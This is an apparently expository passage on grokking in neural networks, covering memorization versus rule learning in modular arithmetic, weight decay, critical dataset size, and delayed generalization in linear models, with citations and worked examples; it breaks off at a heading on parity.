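| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

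During circuit formation, the network gradually switched from using stored answers for its training sums to calculating them with the rule, while its training and test loss stayed the same. The weight norm fell slowly in this phase and sharply during cleanup, when the network removed the stored answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that weight decay drove both phases.

This gradual growth is evidence against the idea that the network suddenly discovers the rule when test accuracy jumps. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that a partly built rule brings little visible benefit.

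But the flat test loss probably makes the rule look more all-or-nothing than it is. The restricted loss began to fall well before the test loss did, so the unfinished circuit would already have helped on unseen sums if it had been alone in the network. The stored answers were still adding large errors to the scores for those sums. The sudden jump therefore came partly from the removal of this interference and only partly from the completion of the circuit.

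Researchers derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network, a limit that the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as typical of the approach. The measures cannot show frequencies that grew for a while but are absent from the finished mechanism, and someone watching the run for the first time would not have known which five frequencies to measure. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

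The phases also don't explain how the circuit gets started when its parts are useless separately. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for two-layer networks. A network's weights start out random, and any random list of numbers contains a little of every frequency, so each neuron begins with weak versions of all the possible waves. The wave that starts out largest and with its phases closest to alignment grows exponentially faster than the rest. By the end of training, each neuron has a single frequency.

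Under this account, the network amplifies a faint copy of the circuit that was there from the start. He et al. also explain how such neurons produce a reliable answer together. Each gives a noisy signal, but those that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote.

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on the full addition table, which leaves no unseen sums to test whether a network has learned the rule or memorized the answers. For networks trained on part of the table, He and colleagues describe an early stage in which the network memorizes with a distorted version of the same waves, then two stages in which weight decay removes the noise and sharpens the waves. Nanda and colleagues instead found that the network doesn't use the final frequencies during memorization, and Gromov saw no periodic structure form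 at that point. The disagreement may be partly about how strong a wave must be to count.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the analysis by He and colleagues, which starts by breaking the weights down into waves and so assumes that waves are the right thing to look for. Waves can represent addition, but that does not mean training must discover them. The paper instead starts from the statistics of the training examples and traces how they shape the largest terms in the gradient, which in turn shape the choice of frequencies.

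### Separate neurons for the rule and the stored answers

In Nanda and colleagues' run, the stored answers and the rule agreed on the training sums, so only an indirect measure could tell them apart. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made the two disagree in *To grok or not to grok*. They trained two-layer networks of 500 neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. A network could fit the resulting false answers, about 1,650 of them, only by storing them.

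Without weight decay, the networks reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the false ones, and also got nearly all the unseen sums right. Power and colleagues had already seen networks generalize despite some false training answers. Doshi and colleagues located memorization and generalization in different neurons.

Doshi and colleagues calculated how closely each neuron's weights followed a single wave. The neurons fell into two groups, one strongly periodic and the other irregular. The researchers then deleted neurons one at a time. When they deleted the least periodic neurons first, the network stopped giving the false answers but still added correctly. Deleting the most periodic neurons first made it unable to add unseen numbers, though it still gave the false answers.

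The two groups also responded differently to deletion, as expected given that their smallest useful parts differ in size. Doshi and colleagues stress that all the periodic neurons compute the sum together and that none does it alone. Each has one frequency and leaves errors that the others must cancel.

Weight decay turned most of the irregular neurons into periodic ones. With enough of it, the networks first reached high accuracy on both the training data and the unseen sums. Training accuracy later dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%, because the networks began giving the true answers to the sums that Doshi and colleagues had corrupted, and they ended up getting every unseen sum right. The rule was already working before the stored false answers disappeared. This fits Nanda and colleagues' cleanup phase and the possibility, left open by DeMoss and colleagues' measurements, that a network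 shrinks because it has found the rule.

The runs without weight decay also show that a network can learn the rule without any pressure to forget. Gromov's networks learned to add with plain gradient descent and nothing that favored small weights, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformers never learned the rule without weight decay or a similar pressure. The networks differed in design, and both Gromov and Doshi and colleagues used a different loss, the squared distance from the correct scores, so these experiments do not show which difference mattered.

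## Why memorization is usually learned first

At the start of training, a network has neither stored answers nor a working rule. Both would reduce the same training error, so whichever develops faster accounts for most of the early reduction. Stored answers usually develop faster, and a likely reason is that their smallest useful part is much smaller than a rule's.

### One weight against a product of two

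A model with only three weights shows the difference. Suppose a stored answer adds an amount w to the score of the right answer, and the score should be 1. A circuit with two parts adds u × v instead, where u could be the strength of the embedding and v the strength of the readout. If the loss is half the squared distance from 1 and the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the single weight at the rate

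dw/dt = 1 − w

and the two factors at the rates

du/dt = (1 − uv) v

dv/dt = (1 − uv) u

The rate for u contains v because a stronger embedding helps only as far as the readout can use it. If u and v start out equal, their product s = uv grows at the rate

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The single weight moves fastest at the start, when the error is largest. The product grows in proportion to its own size, so it starts slowly and speeds up, then levels off near the target. The table shows how far each has moved when u and v both start at 0.01.

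| Time | Single weight | Product of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 63% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 86% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 23% |
| 5 | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94% |

The single weight reaches the halfway point at time 0.7, and the product reaches it at time 4.6. More factors make the start much slower. With three factors that all start at 0.01, the product reaches the halfway point at about time 99. In Gromov's network for modular addition, the useful output of each neuron is a product of three sets of weights.

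So far the two have trained separately. In a network they add to the same score, so the error that drives both is 1 − w − s. The stored answer removes nearly all of this error by time 3 or 4, which leaves almost none to drive the product. The product grows from 0.01% to about 0.07% and then stops. In this model, memorization comes first and also halts the growth of the rule, so something else has to restart it. Weight decay can do this by shrinking the stored answers, which brings back some of the error. It also shrinks u and v, so it helps the rule only if the rule produces more output for the same weight norm than the stored answers do.

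### Why late, and why suddenly

In a 2023 conversation about grokking, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob discuss why generalization sometimes comes after memorization instead of alongside it, and why progress toward it is slow at first and then abruptly fast. Vaintrob found the first question more interesting and had no answer that fully satisfied him. He thought the second had received too much attention, because he considered the answer nearly obvious.

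Memorization may be learned first partly because the general circuit, though more efficient once complete, contributes little to the gradient early in training. A stored answer takes only about one weight, so random variation in training can easily produce a weak version of it, which gradient descent then strengthens.

Hänni considered how memorization could come first if general and memorizing circuits were both present from the start and grew at different speeds. He suggested that a general circuit might begin as "a much smaller serial product of weights", which would make its early gradients smaller. This is the mechanism of the two-factor model. In a later analysis of modular addition, Hänni and colleagues found that faint waves in the initial weights grow into the finished circuit, which also supports growth from the start over a random search.

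Hänni also mentioned an advantage for the general circuit, which gets a push from every training example, while a stored answer gets one only from its own example. This advantage is large with 3,831 training sums, but the two-factor model ignores it by giving both the same push. For memorization to come first, the general circuit has to start out weak enough to outweigh this advantage, and neither speaker had a calculation showing that it does.

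Stored answers also have the advantage that a large network can learn them in parallel. Hänni models the change in weights that would best improve each answer as a random direction. In a network with 200,000 weights, two random directions are almost perpendicular. If the network moves along the sum of all 3,831 directions, one for each answer, the interference from the other 3,830 is typically only about 14% of the useful push on any one answer. A single step can therefore improve nearly all the stored answers.

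This argument was a problem for Vaintrob's answer to the second question, which explained the abruptness by competition. At first, many possible general circuits pull the weights in different directions and largely cancel out. Once one becomes stronger than the others, the gradient increasingly favors it. But if stored answers can all grow together, general circuits might be able to do so too. Vaintrob replied that his own networks' embeddings had too few dimensions for every frequency, since each frequency needs two. He then conceded that Nanda and colleagues' network did have enough dimensions, and that his remaining argument was somewhat circular. He said that perhaps the second question "shouldn't be considered obvious".

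He still found the abruptness unsurprising and easy to see in experiments. In one of his networks, five frequencies grew and the others stayed low, although the embedding had room for twelve. The two-factor model explains part of this without any competition, because a single product follows an S-shaped curve. It doesn't explain why some frequencies grow and others don't.

### Efficiency and the critical dataset size

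Varma and colleagues explain grokking by arguing that a general circuit takes longer to learn than a memorizing one but needs a smaller weight norm to produce the same outputs. The network therefore memorizes first, and weight decay then favors a shift to the general circuit.

A simulation with two ready-made circuits tested whether these differences are enough. One circuit gives the right answer on all inputs. The other is right on the training data and confidently wrong on the test data. Training changes only the strength of each circuit, which is the product of two factors. One factor starts at zero in both circuits. The other starts at 1 in the memorizing circuit and at 0.005 in the general one, so training initially pushes the general circuit 1/200 as hard.

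A simulation by Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking when the memorizing circuit needed twice the norm of the general one. Training loss fell early, the general circuit began to grow noticeably around step 2,500, and test loss fell after that. When the general circuit needed the larger norm instead, test loss stayed high. When both circuits had the same start, training and test loss fell together.

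The simulation shows that a slow start and a lower norm are sufficient for grokking. It can't show why real general circuits start slowly, because Varma and colleagues set the starting values by hand. They leave that question open. One possible explanation is the size of the circuit's smallest useful part.

They do offer a reason why the general circuit needs less norm, which parallels the earlier comparison of program sizes. As the dataset grows, a general circuit's norm should stay the same, while a memorizing circuit's norm should rise. With very few examples, memorization should need less norm. At some *critical dataset size*, the two should be equally efficient.

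Varma and colleagues give no formula for this size, but a simplified one follows from their argument. Let R be the squared norm that the general circuit needs to produce a certain score, and let c be the squared norm needed to store one answer with the same score. If each stored answer uses its own weights, storing D answers takes cD. Weight decay of strength α then adds a penalty of αR/2 for the general circuit and αcD/2 for the memorizing one. The two are equal when

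D = R/c

The strength α cancels out. Stronger weight decay may make the change happen sooner, but it shouldn't change the critical size.

Varma and colleagues tested how the norms depend on the data by training some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. They trained others on large parts of the addition table modulo 113 and kept those in which more than 95% of the output followed the addition circuit's cosine waves. For the same score, the norm rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks but not in the general ones. The results varied considerably with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than general ones.

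A more surprising prediction is that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training them on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this *ungrokking*. The networks saw no new or conflicting examples, so the only change was that there was less to memorize. The drop was sharp and came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, mostly at dataset sizes that barely depended on weight decay.

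Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both solutions. In Varma and colleagues' analysis, the most efficient circuit ends up with all the strength if doubling all the weights multiplies the output by four or more. Otherwise, the circuits share the strength unequally. With their simulation's settings, the general circuit would end up eight times as strong as the memorizing one.

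Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures in 200 runs, each trained on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, or 12 to 16% of the table. In at least six runs, test accuracy rose late and stopped partway, which they call *semi-grokking*. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before improving further. One run with 1,532 examples reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. They suspect that the networks in such runs learn one general circuit first and later a more efficient one that takes longer to learn.

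The two sets of experiments give different critical sizes. Networks that had already learned the rule kept a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples. A network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept, because where training starts and how it proceeds affect which circuits a network ends up with.

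In another comparison that bears directly on conceptual hardness, networks that began with the rule finished with a lower training loss on small datasets than networks that began with random weights. A better solution therefore existed for the same data, but the networks with random weights had not reached it by the end of training, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which solution a network learns.

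The account also depends heavily on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has other tendencies that favor efficient circuits. Vaintrob calls it a "persistent myth" that grokking needs explicit regularization, although he uses "grokking" for any sudden generalization, delayed or not. Some researchers attribute the delay to the size of the initial weights or to instabilities in training, rather than to the size of the circuits.

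A further assumption is that the task has only two groups of solutions, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues think this holds for modular arithmetic but not for tasks such as language, where a network needs many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly the network learns them. With a series of intermediate circuits, training would progress more gradually, without a sudden jump.

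In *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023), Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla found a similar change from one circuit to another in a network trained on sparse parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones among a few hidden positions in a string is odd or even. They describe grokking as a competition between a dense subnetwork, which uses many neurons, and a sparse one, which uses few. The sparse subnetwork generalizes, and its weight norm grows as test accuracy rises. Once complete, the general solution is the smaller of the two, as in modular addition. Vaintrob thinks sparsity is useful for isolating general circuits but doubts that it covers many of the interesting cases.

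### Timing the two processes separately

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long networks of different sizes take to memorize and to generalize. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the table for modular division, with each of the ten primes from 97 to 139 as the modulus. The *generalization time* is the number of epochs until a network gets 99% of the unseen divisions right.

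The *memorization time* is the number of epochs a network of the same size took to reach 99% accuracy on the same number of training examples, but with random inputs and random answers. No rule connects these examples, so the network can only store them.

They also measured how much the networks can store, which came to about 0.785 bits per weight. For a modulus of 113, the training data consist of 6,328 divisions, whose answers take about 43,000 bits if the network stores them one by one. A network with about 55,000 weights would have just enough room. Song and Ye call the share of a network's capacity that the data would fill the *capacity fraction*, f. The memorization times for all their networks and datasets fell close to a single curve:

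memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs

The fit covers values of f from 0.02 to 0.51. By the formula, memorization takes about 37 epochs if the data would fill a tenth of the network's capacity, and about 3,100 if they would fill half.

Larger networks also learn the rule faster, but size affects generalization time less than memorization time. Doubling the number of weights cuts the generalization time to slightly under half. If the data would fill half of a network's capacity, doubling its weights cuts the memorization time to about a sixteenth. Generalization is therefore faster than memorization in small networks, but memorization becomes faster once networks pass the size at which the two times are equal.

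Small networks generalized at once, even when they had enough capacity to memorize. By Song and Ye's estimate, a network with about 137,000 weights could store nearly three times as many answers as the training set contained for a modulus of 107, yet in at least one of ten runs it learned the rule without delay. Memorization comes first only if the network has room to store the answers and stores them faster than it learns the rule.

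Song and Ye used the network size at which the two times are equal to predict the smallest network that showed a delay in all ten runs. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the predictions were about 48% too large. They still added information to a prediction based on storage capacity alone.

These delays are mostly short. Song and Ye count any delay of at least one epoch, and near the boundary the shortest delay in ten runs was often between one and five epochs. The experiment therefore shows which process finishes first, but it does little to explain why Nanda and colleagues' network took thousands of epochs to generalize after fitting its training data.

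The generalization time and the delay are also not fully independent, because both come from the same accuracy curves and a network may be memorizing some answers while it learns the rule. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. When measured without dropout, memorization appeared 2 to 14 times faster, which would shift the point where the two times are equal.

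### A prediction for larger primes

Song and Ye then used their measurements to predict what would happen with larger primes. For this they fitted a second pair of formulas, where p is the prime and P the number of weights:

generalization time = A p^a P^(−b), with b ≈ 1.11

memorization time = B e^(γf), with B ≈ 2.94 and γ ≈ 15.5

For a given prime, f is inversely proportional to P. Setting the two times equal and taking logarithms gives

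γf − b ln f = a constant that depends on p

The left side is smallest when f = b/γ, or about 0.07. If the constant is larger than this minimum, memorization and generalization take equally long at two network sizes, and memorization is faster only between them. Smaller networks have too little space to memorize quickly. In much larger networks, the predicted memorization time levels off at about three epochs, while the predicted generalization time keeps falling. As the prime grows, there is more data to store, and the range between the two sizes shrinks. According to the formulas, the range disappears at a prime of about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Above that, no network size should produce a delay in every run.

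In tests with larger primes, the range did narrow. For 193, 197 and 199, none of the network sizes tested had a delay in all ten runs. But there were five exceptions above 168: three at 173, one at 181 and one at 191. All five fall within the 95% interval, so they contradict the exact cutoff more than the general trend.

Song and Ye tested the formulas more directly by measuring both times for six primes from 173 to 197. For each prime, they found a network size at which the two times were equal, although the formulas predict that no such size exists. At 197, one network generalized late in eight of ten runs, so delays were less consistent but still occurred. The predicted cutoff also lies at a capacity fraction well below the range used to fit the formulas.

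Another prediction was more accurate. Training on a smaller share of the table leaves less to memorize, so delays should return even for large primes. They did for the prime 197, where the delay became consistent in networks with about 760,000 weights when they trained on 40% of the table, and in networks with about 107,000 weights when they trained on 25%.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to other settings. The predicted and observed sizes usually remained linked when the weight decay, learning rate, share of training data or arithmetic operation changed, but the gap between them varied. The experiments on network depth and the size of the initial weights gave too few usable results to settle the question. Song and Ye's theoretical models also fail to reproduce the observed generalization times, so the general claim that memorization and generalization race each other is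 better supported than any particular number.

### How more data changes the race

Larger datasets make memorization harder, but they don't always help a network learn the rule. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (Lee and No, 2026) describes a task in which increasing the dataset beyond some size slows learning of the rule. The task comes from a method for comparing DNA sequences. Given two strings of five letters, a small transformer has to fill in a six-by-six table. Each inner entry is the largest of three values, calculated from the neighboring entries above, to the left, and diagonally above to the left. An answer counts as correct only if the whole table is right.

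The networks needed the fewest training steps to generalize with a medium-sized dataset. With a larger one, they took longer to reach the same accuracy on both training and unseen inputs. For multiplication of three-digit numbers, however, more data sped up generalization until the benefit leveled off.

At smaller dataset sizes, around the point where the networks began to generalize, adding examples could make them fit the training data in fewer steps. If the networks were only memorizing, more examples should take more steps to fit. From this, So and colleagues infer that a partly learned rule in this task already answers some of the training examples, which leaves fewer to memorize.

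In one experiment, the table in each answer was followed by four random bits. The table follows the rule, but a network can learn the random bits only by memorizing them. Networks trained on little data learned both at about the same speed, while those trained on more data learned the whole table before the four bits, although the table is much longer. In the runs with more data, generalization began before memorization was complete. Early in these runs, training accuracy on the table was roughly the sum of accuracy on unseen tables and accuracy on the random bits, as one would expect if the rule and the stored answers both contributed.

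The networks also took longer to memorize the random bits as the dataset grew. This could explain part of the slowdown if the networks were also memorizing parts of the tables they couldn't yet calculate, but the experiment doesn't show why multiplication has no slowdown.

To look for another cause, So and colleagues used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row updates step by step based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbors differ. If all inputs are equally common, one neighbor alone gives no information about the result. But in a small random sample, one neighbor will usually match the result slightly more or less than half the time. These chance correlations are typically around 10% with 100 independent cases and around 1% with 10,000.

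Networks learning Rule 90 slowed down on large datasets, as they had with the DNA tables. In a small dataset, a single neighbor can correlate with the output by chance. Responding to that neighbor then lowers the training error, so the network can benefit from learning part of the rule before the rest is in place. More data weakens these correlations and makes the first part of the rule harder to find. When So and colleagues deliberately added such correlations to the training data, the networks learned the rule faster, even though the test data stayed unbiased. When they balanced the data to remove the information from single cells in the first step, the networks took longer to fit it.

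## Does a long delay show that the rule was hard to find?

A network may fit its training data in 1,000 steps but need a million to answer unseen inputs correctly, even if the rule was not hard to find. The best evidence for this comes from linear models, which only multiply each input by a weight and add the results. A linear model has no circuit to assemble, yet it can fit its training data long before it does well on unseen inputs.

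### A delay with nothing to discover

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) solved the training of linear models exactly and found such delays. The delays arise because training data vary more in some directions than in others. A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose the correct answer is x + y. The model starts with both weights at 0 and has to raise both to 1. In unseen data, x and y each have a variance of 1, but in the training data y happens to have a variance of only 0.001. A wrong weight for x causes large training errors, so gradient descent soon corrects it. A wrong weight for y hardly affects the training error, so the slope for that weight is only a thousandth as steep. With very small steps, the mean squared errors at time t are

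training error = e^(−2t) + 0.001 e^(−0.002t)

test error = e^(−2t) + e^(−0.002t)

Measuring accuracy requires a cutoff. In the table, an answer counts as right if it is within 0.1 of the correct value, and the inputs are assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Time | Training error | Training accuracy | Test error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8% | 2.0 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.003 | 91% | 1.0 | 8% |
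| 10 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.98 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.14 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 0.00002 | 100% | 0.018 | 54% |
| 3,000 | 0.000002 | 100% | 0.0025 | 96% |

Test accuracy takes about 300 times as long as training accuracy to get close to 100%, but no discovery happens along the way. From about time 3, the test error halves every 350 units of time, and accuracy rises when the error gets down to the size of the cutoff. Levi and colleagues write of their own cutoff that "nothing particularly interesting is happening at this threshold".

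Such uneven variation is common in small random samples. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 training examples, the variance in the direction where the examples vary least is about 47% of its true value, but with 1,111 examples it is about 0.3%. The delay is therefore longest when there are about as many examples as inputs. With fewer examples than inputs, the training data don't vary at all in some directions, so without weight decay the model never corrects its errors there.

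Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that weight decay turns this permanent failure into a delay. Their proof covers even the rule "always answer zero". The model starts with random weights, so its answers are wrong at first. Training corrects the weights only in the directions the training data cover, and weight decay slowly shrinks them in the other directions. With 1,000 weights, 100 random examples, a step size of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, their formulas imply that the model fits the training data within roughly 1,500 steps but needs at least 12,000 to do well on unseen data. With a tenth of the weight decay, it needs at least 120,000. A researcher can therefore make the delay as long as desired by lowering the weight decay, without changing the rule.

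*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports that adding useless inputs also lengthens the delay. It describes delayed generalization in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that doesn't use neural networks.

The effect doesn't depend on a numerical cutoff either. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes delays in models that sort inputs into two classes, when a flat boundary can only just separate the training examples. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) identifies another cause of delay in such models. If one class has more training examples close to the boundary, those examples push the boundary toward the other class, and it moves back extremely slowly.

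This last case is weaker evidence than it first appears. On ordinary test data, Vedantam and colleagues' model reached nearly 100% accuracy within about 100 epochs. Only test points chosen to lie very close to the boundary took about 100,000 epochs, and the researchers say they did not observe grokking in its usual form.

Linear models also differ from the networks that learn modular arithmetic. In Levi and colleagues' solution without weight decay, the test error never rises, whereas in Power and colleagues' best-known run it rose for most of the delay. Nanda and colleagues observed a circuit forming during the delay. So linear models don't explain everything that happens in those networks, but they show that a long delay alone is not evidence that a rule is hard to find.

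### Other causes in neural networks

*Omnigrok* (2023), by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, attributes the delay to the size of the weights. A network can fit its training data over a wide range of weight norms, but it generalizes only in a narrower one. If the weights start large, the network can fit the training data while their norm is still too high, and weight decay then takes a long time to bring it down.

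Linear models show a similar but modest effect. In Xu and colleagues' formulas, the time to generalize grows only with the logarithm of the initial variance of the weights. In Levi and colleagues' model, larger initial weights have the same effect as a stricter cutoff for counting an answer as correct.

Kumar and colleagues (2024) and Lyu and colleagues (2024) focus on a network's features, the quantities it calculates from the inputs before combining them into an answer. Early in training, the weights may change so little that the features stay close to their random starting values. The network then behaves like a linear model applied to those features, which can be enough to fit the training data. It generalizes only later, when the features change. Lyu and colleagues proved that networks with large initial weights and weight decay switch sharply from the first kind of training to the second.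 But Xu and colleagues point out that the proof does not guarantee that the network will then do well on unseen inputs.

This account does not rule out that the rule is hard to find. For modular addition, the new features include the circles on which the network places the numbers, and these circles are part of what it has to find. A period with nearly fixed features would explain why the search starts late, but the search could still be hard once it starts.

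Adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, can cause repeated spikes in the loss late in training. Thilak and colleagues (2022) call these spikes slingshots and link them to the jump in test accuracy. But slingshots can't be necessary for a delay, because Levi and colleagues' linear models have delays under plain gradient descent.

Prieto and colleagues (2025) attribute some networks' failure to generalize without weight decay to rounding error. Suppose the right answer's score is about 17 higher than every other score. Its probability is then so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed loss on that example is zero, and the example no longer helps raise the right answer's score. If this happens on all the training examples, learning can stall, even though exact arithmetic would still give a small gradient. So even a complete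 failure to generalize does not prove that the rule was hard to find.

### Formulas for the delay

Three papers from 2026 try to predict when a network will generalize. If the difficulty of the rule controlled the delay, a good formula for the delay should need some measure of that difficulty.

The simplest formula comes from Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They assume that a memorizing network has a large weight norm and that it generalizes once weight decay has brought the norm down to what the rule needs. If the squared norm shrinks by a fraction γ at each step, this takes about

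delay = (1/γ) × ln(squared norm at memorization / squared norm after generalization)

Across 49 runs on addition with seven different moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. In a separate check on 60 runs with the same modulus and training settings, the predictions were off by 34.6% on average, and 57 of the 60 were too long.

The formula contains no measure of how hard the rule is to reach. The norm after generalization depends on the rule, but it measures the size of the finished solution, while conceptual hardness concerns the size of the smallest useful part. Truong and colleagues argue that only the norms and the rate of shrinking matter, not the algebraic structure of the task.

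Their comparison of two tasks fits the formula poorly. For a modulus of 97, the delay was about 960 steps for addition and 3,320 for multiplication. They attribute the longer delay to the larger norm of the networks that had memorized multiplication. But the formula uses the logarithm of the norm ratio, which was only about a quarter larger for multiplication, and the norm also shrank slightly faster for that task. With their published averages, the formula predicts a delay about 10% longer for multiplication, but the measured delay was 3.5 times as long.

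A harder rule probably doesn't explain the rest. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and multiplying two powers of 5 means adding their exponents modulo 96. Since the network receives numbers as unrelated symbols, multiplication is equivalent to addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, except for products with zero, which make up about 2% of the table. Two almost identical rules had very different delays, so something else about the runs must have mattered. Small details can greatly affect the norm. In the addition runs, for example, networks that also received an equals sign as input had a squared norm about 50% larger at memorization.

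Instead of starting from a theory, Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with 384 combinations of settings on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted a formula to the number of steps these runs took to generalize, counted from the start of training:

steps ∝ width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × learning rate^(−0.50) × weight decay^(−0.64)

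Doubling the share of the table used for training makes a network generalize about four times as fast, while doubling the network's width makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps. Adding interactions between the settings and a label for the task raises this to 82%.

Kataria estimates that task-specific structure accounts for about 3% of the variation, but the task label records only whether a network was learning addition or division, not how difficult the task was. The two tasks are similar, because division is addition with renamed symbols except when the number being divided is zero. A sweep over these tasks could not reveal a large effect of the rule even if one existed, so the 3% figure is little evidence about hard rules.

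Kataria's results also complicate the norm formula. Among the runs whose norms Kataria tracked, 14 had a clear delay. In all 14, the norm fell before the network generalized, as Truong and colleagues would expect. But the norm at memorization barely predicted when the network would generalize (rank correlation 0.06). The speed of the norm's fall was a better predictor.

Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, treat training as partly random movement through the space of possible weights. They describe memorizing solutions as a shell around a core of general solutions with smaller norms, and the delay as the time it takes to move from the shell to the core. The theory's variables are the learning rate, the number of examples used in each step, and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

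It predicts, for instance, that raising the learning rate first lowers the norm at memorization and then raises it. Luo and colleagues found this U-shape in networks trained to combine permutations of five objects. Their formula for this norm depends on the task only through constants, so any effect of the rule's difficulty would be contained in them.

### Shortening the delay on the same task

Training settings have large effects even when the task stays the same. Truong and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) varied the activation function, the calculation each neuron applies to its total input. ReLU and GELU are two common choices. All the networks in the table learned addition modulo 97.

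| Change | Measure | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.002 | Steps until generalization | 100,350 | 840 | 119 times |
| Weight decay from 0.1 to 1 | Steps until generalization | 12,700 | 2,100 | 6 times |
| Activation function from ReLU to GELU | Steps between memorization and generalization | 196,800 | 45,600 | 4.3 times |

These changes don't always help. With a weight decay of 5, none of Truong and colleagues' networks generalized. With a different learning rate, weight decay and width, none of Manir and Rupa's five GELU networks generalized within 400,000 steps, while two of the five ReLU networks did. The choice between a transformer and a simpler network mattered less than Manir and Rupa's first measurements suggested. The transformer's delay was initially 2.2 times as long as the simpler network's, but only 1.1 times as long with better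 settings.

Chance alone also has a large effect on the delay. Manir and Rupa trained five two-layer networks with identical settings and different random starting weights. Four had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not generalize within 400,000. Someone who saw only one run could have concluded that the rule was fairly easy, very hard or impossible to find, depending on the run.

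Lee and colleagues (2024) achieved the largest speed-up from a change in the training method itself. Manir and Rupa report that Lee's team made networks generalize more than 50 times faster by amplifying the part of the gradient that changes slowly from step to step. The rule may take so long to learn because the unfinished circuit gets a weak but steady push while other influences on the weights keep changing direction. Amplifying the steady part would then help the circuit most. This explanation would fit Hänni's suggestion that a general circuit starts out with very small gradients.

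### Separating delay from difficulty

A defender of conceptual hardness can accept all of these results. They show that a delay can occur without a hard rule and that its length depends heavily on the training settings, but they don't show that networks can find every rule. A change may also speed up learning by making a hard search easier, in which case the rule was still hard to find without it.

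A hard rule may also produce no delay. If a network never learns the rule, there is no delay to measure, as in Power and colleagues' runs on x³ + xy² + y. Or a network may take so long to fit the training data that it learns the rule at the same time. Truong and colleagues saw no delay in any of 15 runs on sparse parity with three hidden positions, even though Vaintrob gives parity as an extreme example of a rule that is hard to learn.

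A better test would vary the rule and keep everything else the same. It could compare addition modulo 120 with the composition of permutations of five objects. Both have 120 symbols and a table of 14,400 entries in which every answer appears exactly once in each row and column, so storing an answer takes 6.9 bits in either task. The same network could train on both with the same optimizer, initial weights and positions in the table. Rescaling the weights to a fixed norm after every step would rule out a slow decline in the norm as the cause of any difference.

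Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first would start some networks with the finished rule, as in Varma and colleagues' experiments, to check that the rule fits within the chosen norm. The second would compare how long networks take to learn addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 without zero. These two rules are identical apart from the names of the symbols, so any difference in learning time would show how much variation to expect by chance.

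If networks that started with the permutation rule kept it, but networks that started without it took much longer to find it than to find addition, that would be direct evidence of conceptual hardness. Power and colleagues partly tested this by training the same kind of network on many operations, and Truong and colleagues by comparing addition with multiplication, but neither team held the weight norm fixed.

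## A rule that gives no signal until it is complete: parity

Parity is Vaintrob's extreme example of a short rule that gradient descent cannot find. Researchers can prove how little guidance training gets toward the rule, whereas for modular addition they can only measure how long a network takes to reach it.

The task uses strings of n bits and a secret subset of the n positions. The correct answer for a string is 1 if it has an odd number of ones at the secret positions and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their answers and has to predict the answers for new strings. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, so specifying the right one takes n bits. For n = 100, that is 100 bits, while a complete list of answers has about 10³⁰ entries.

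### Solving parity with linear equations

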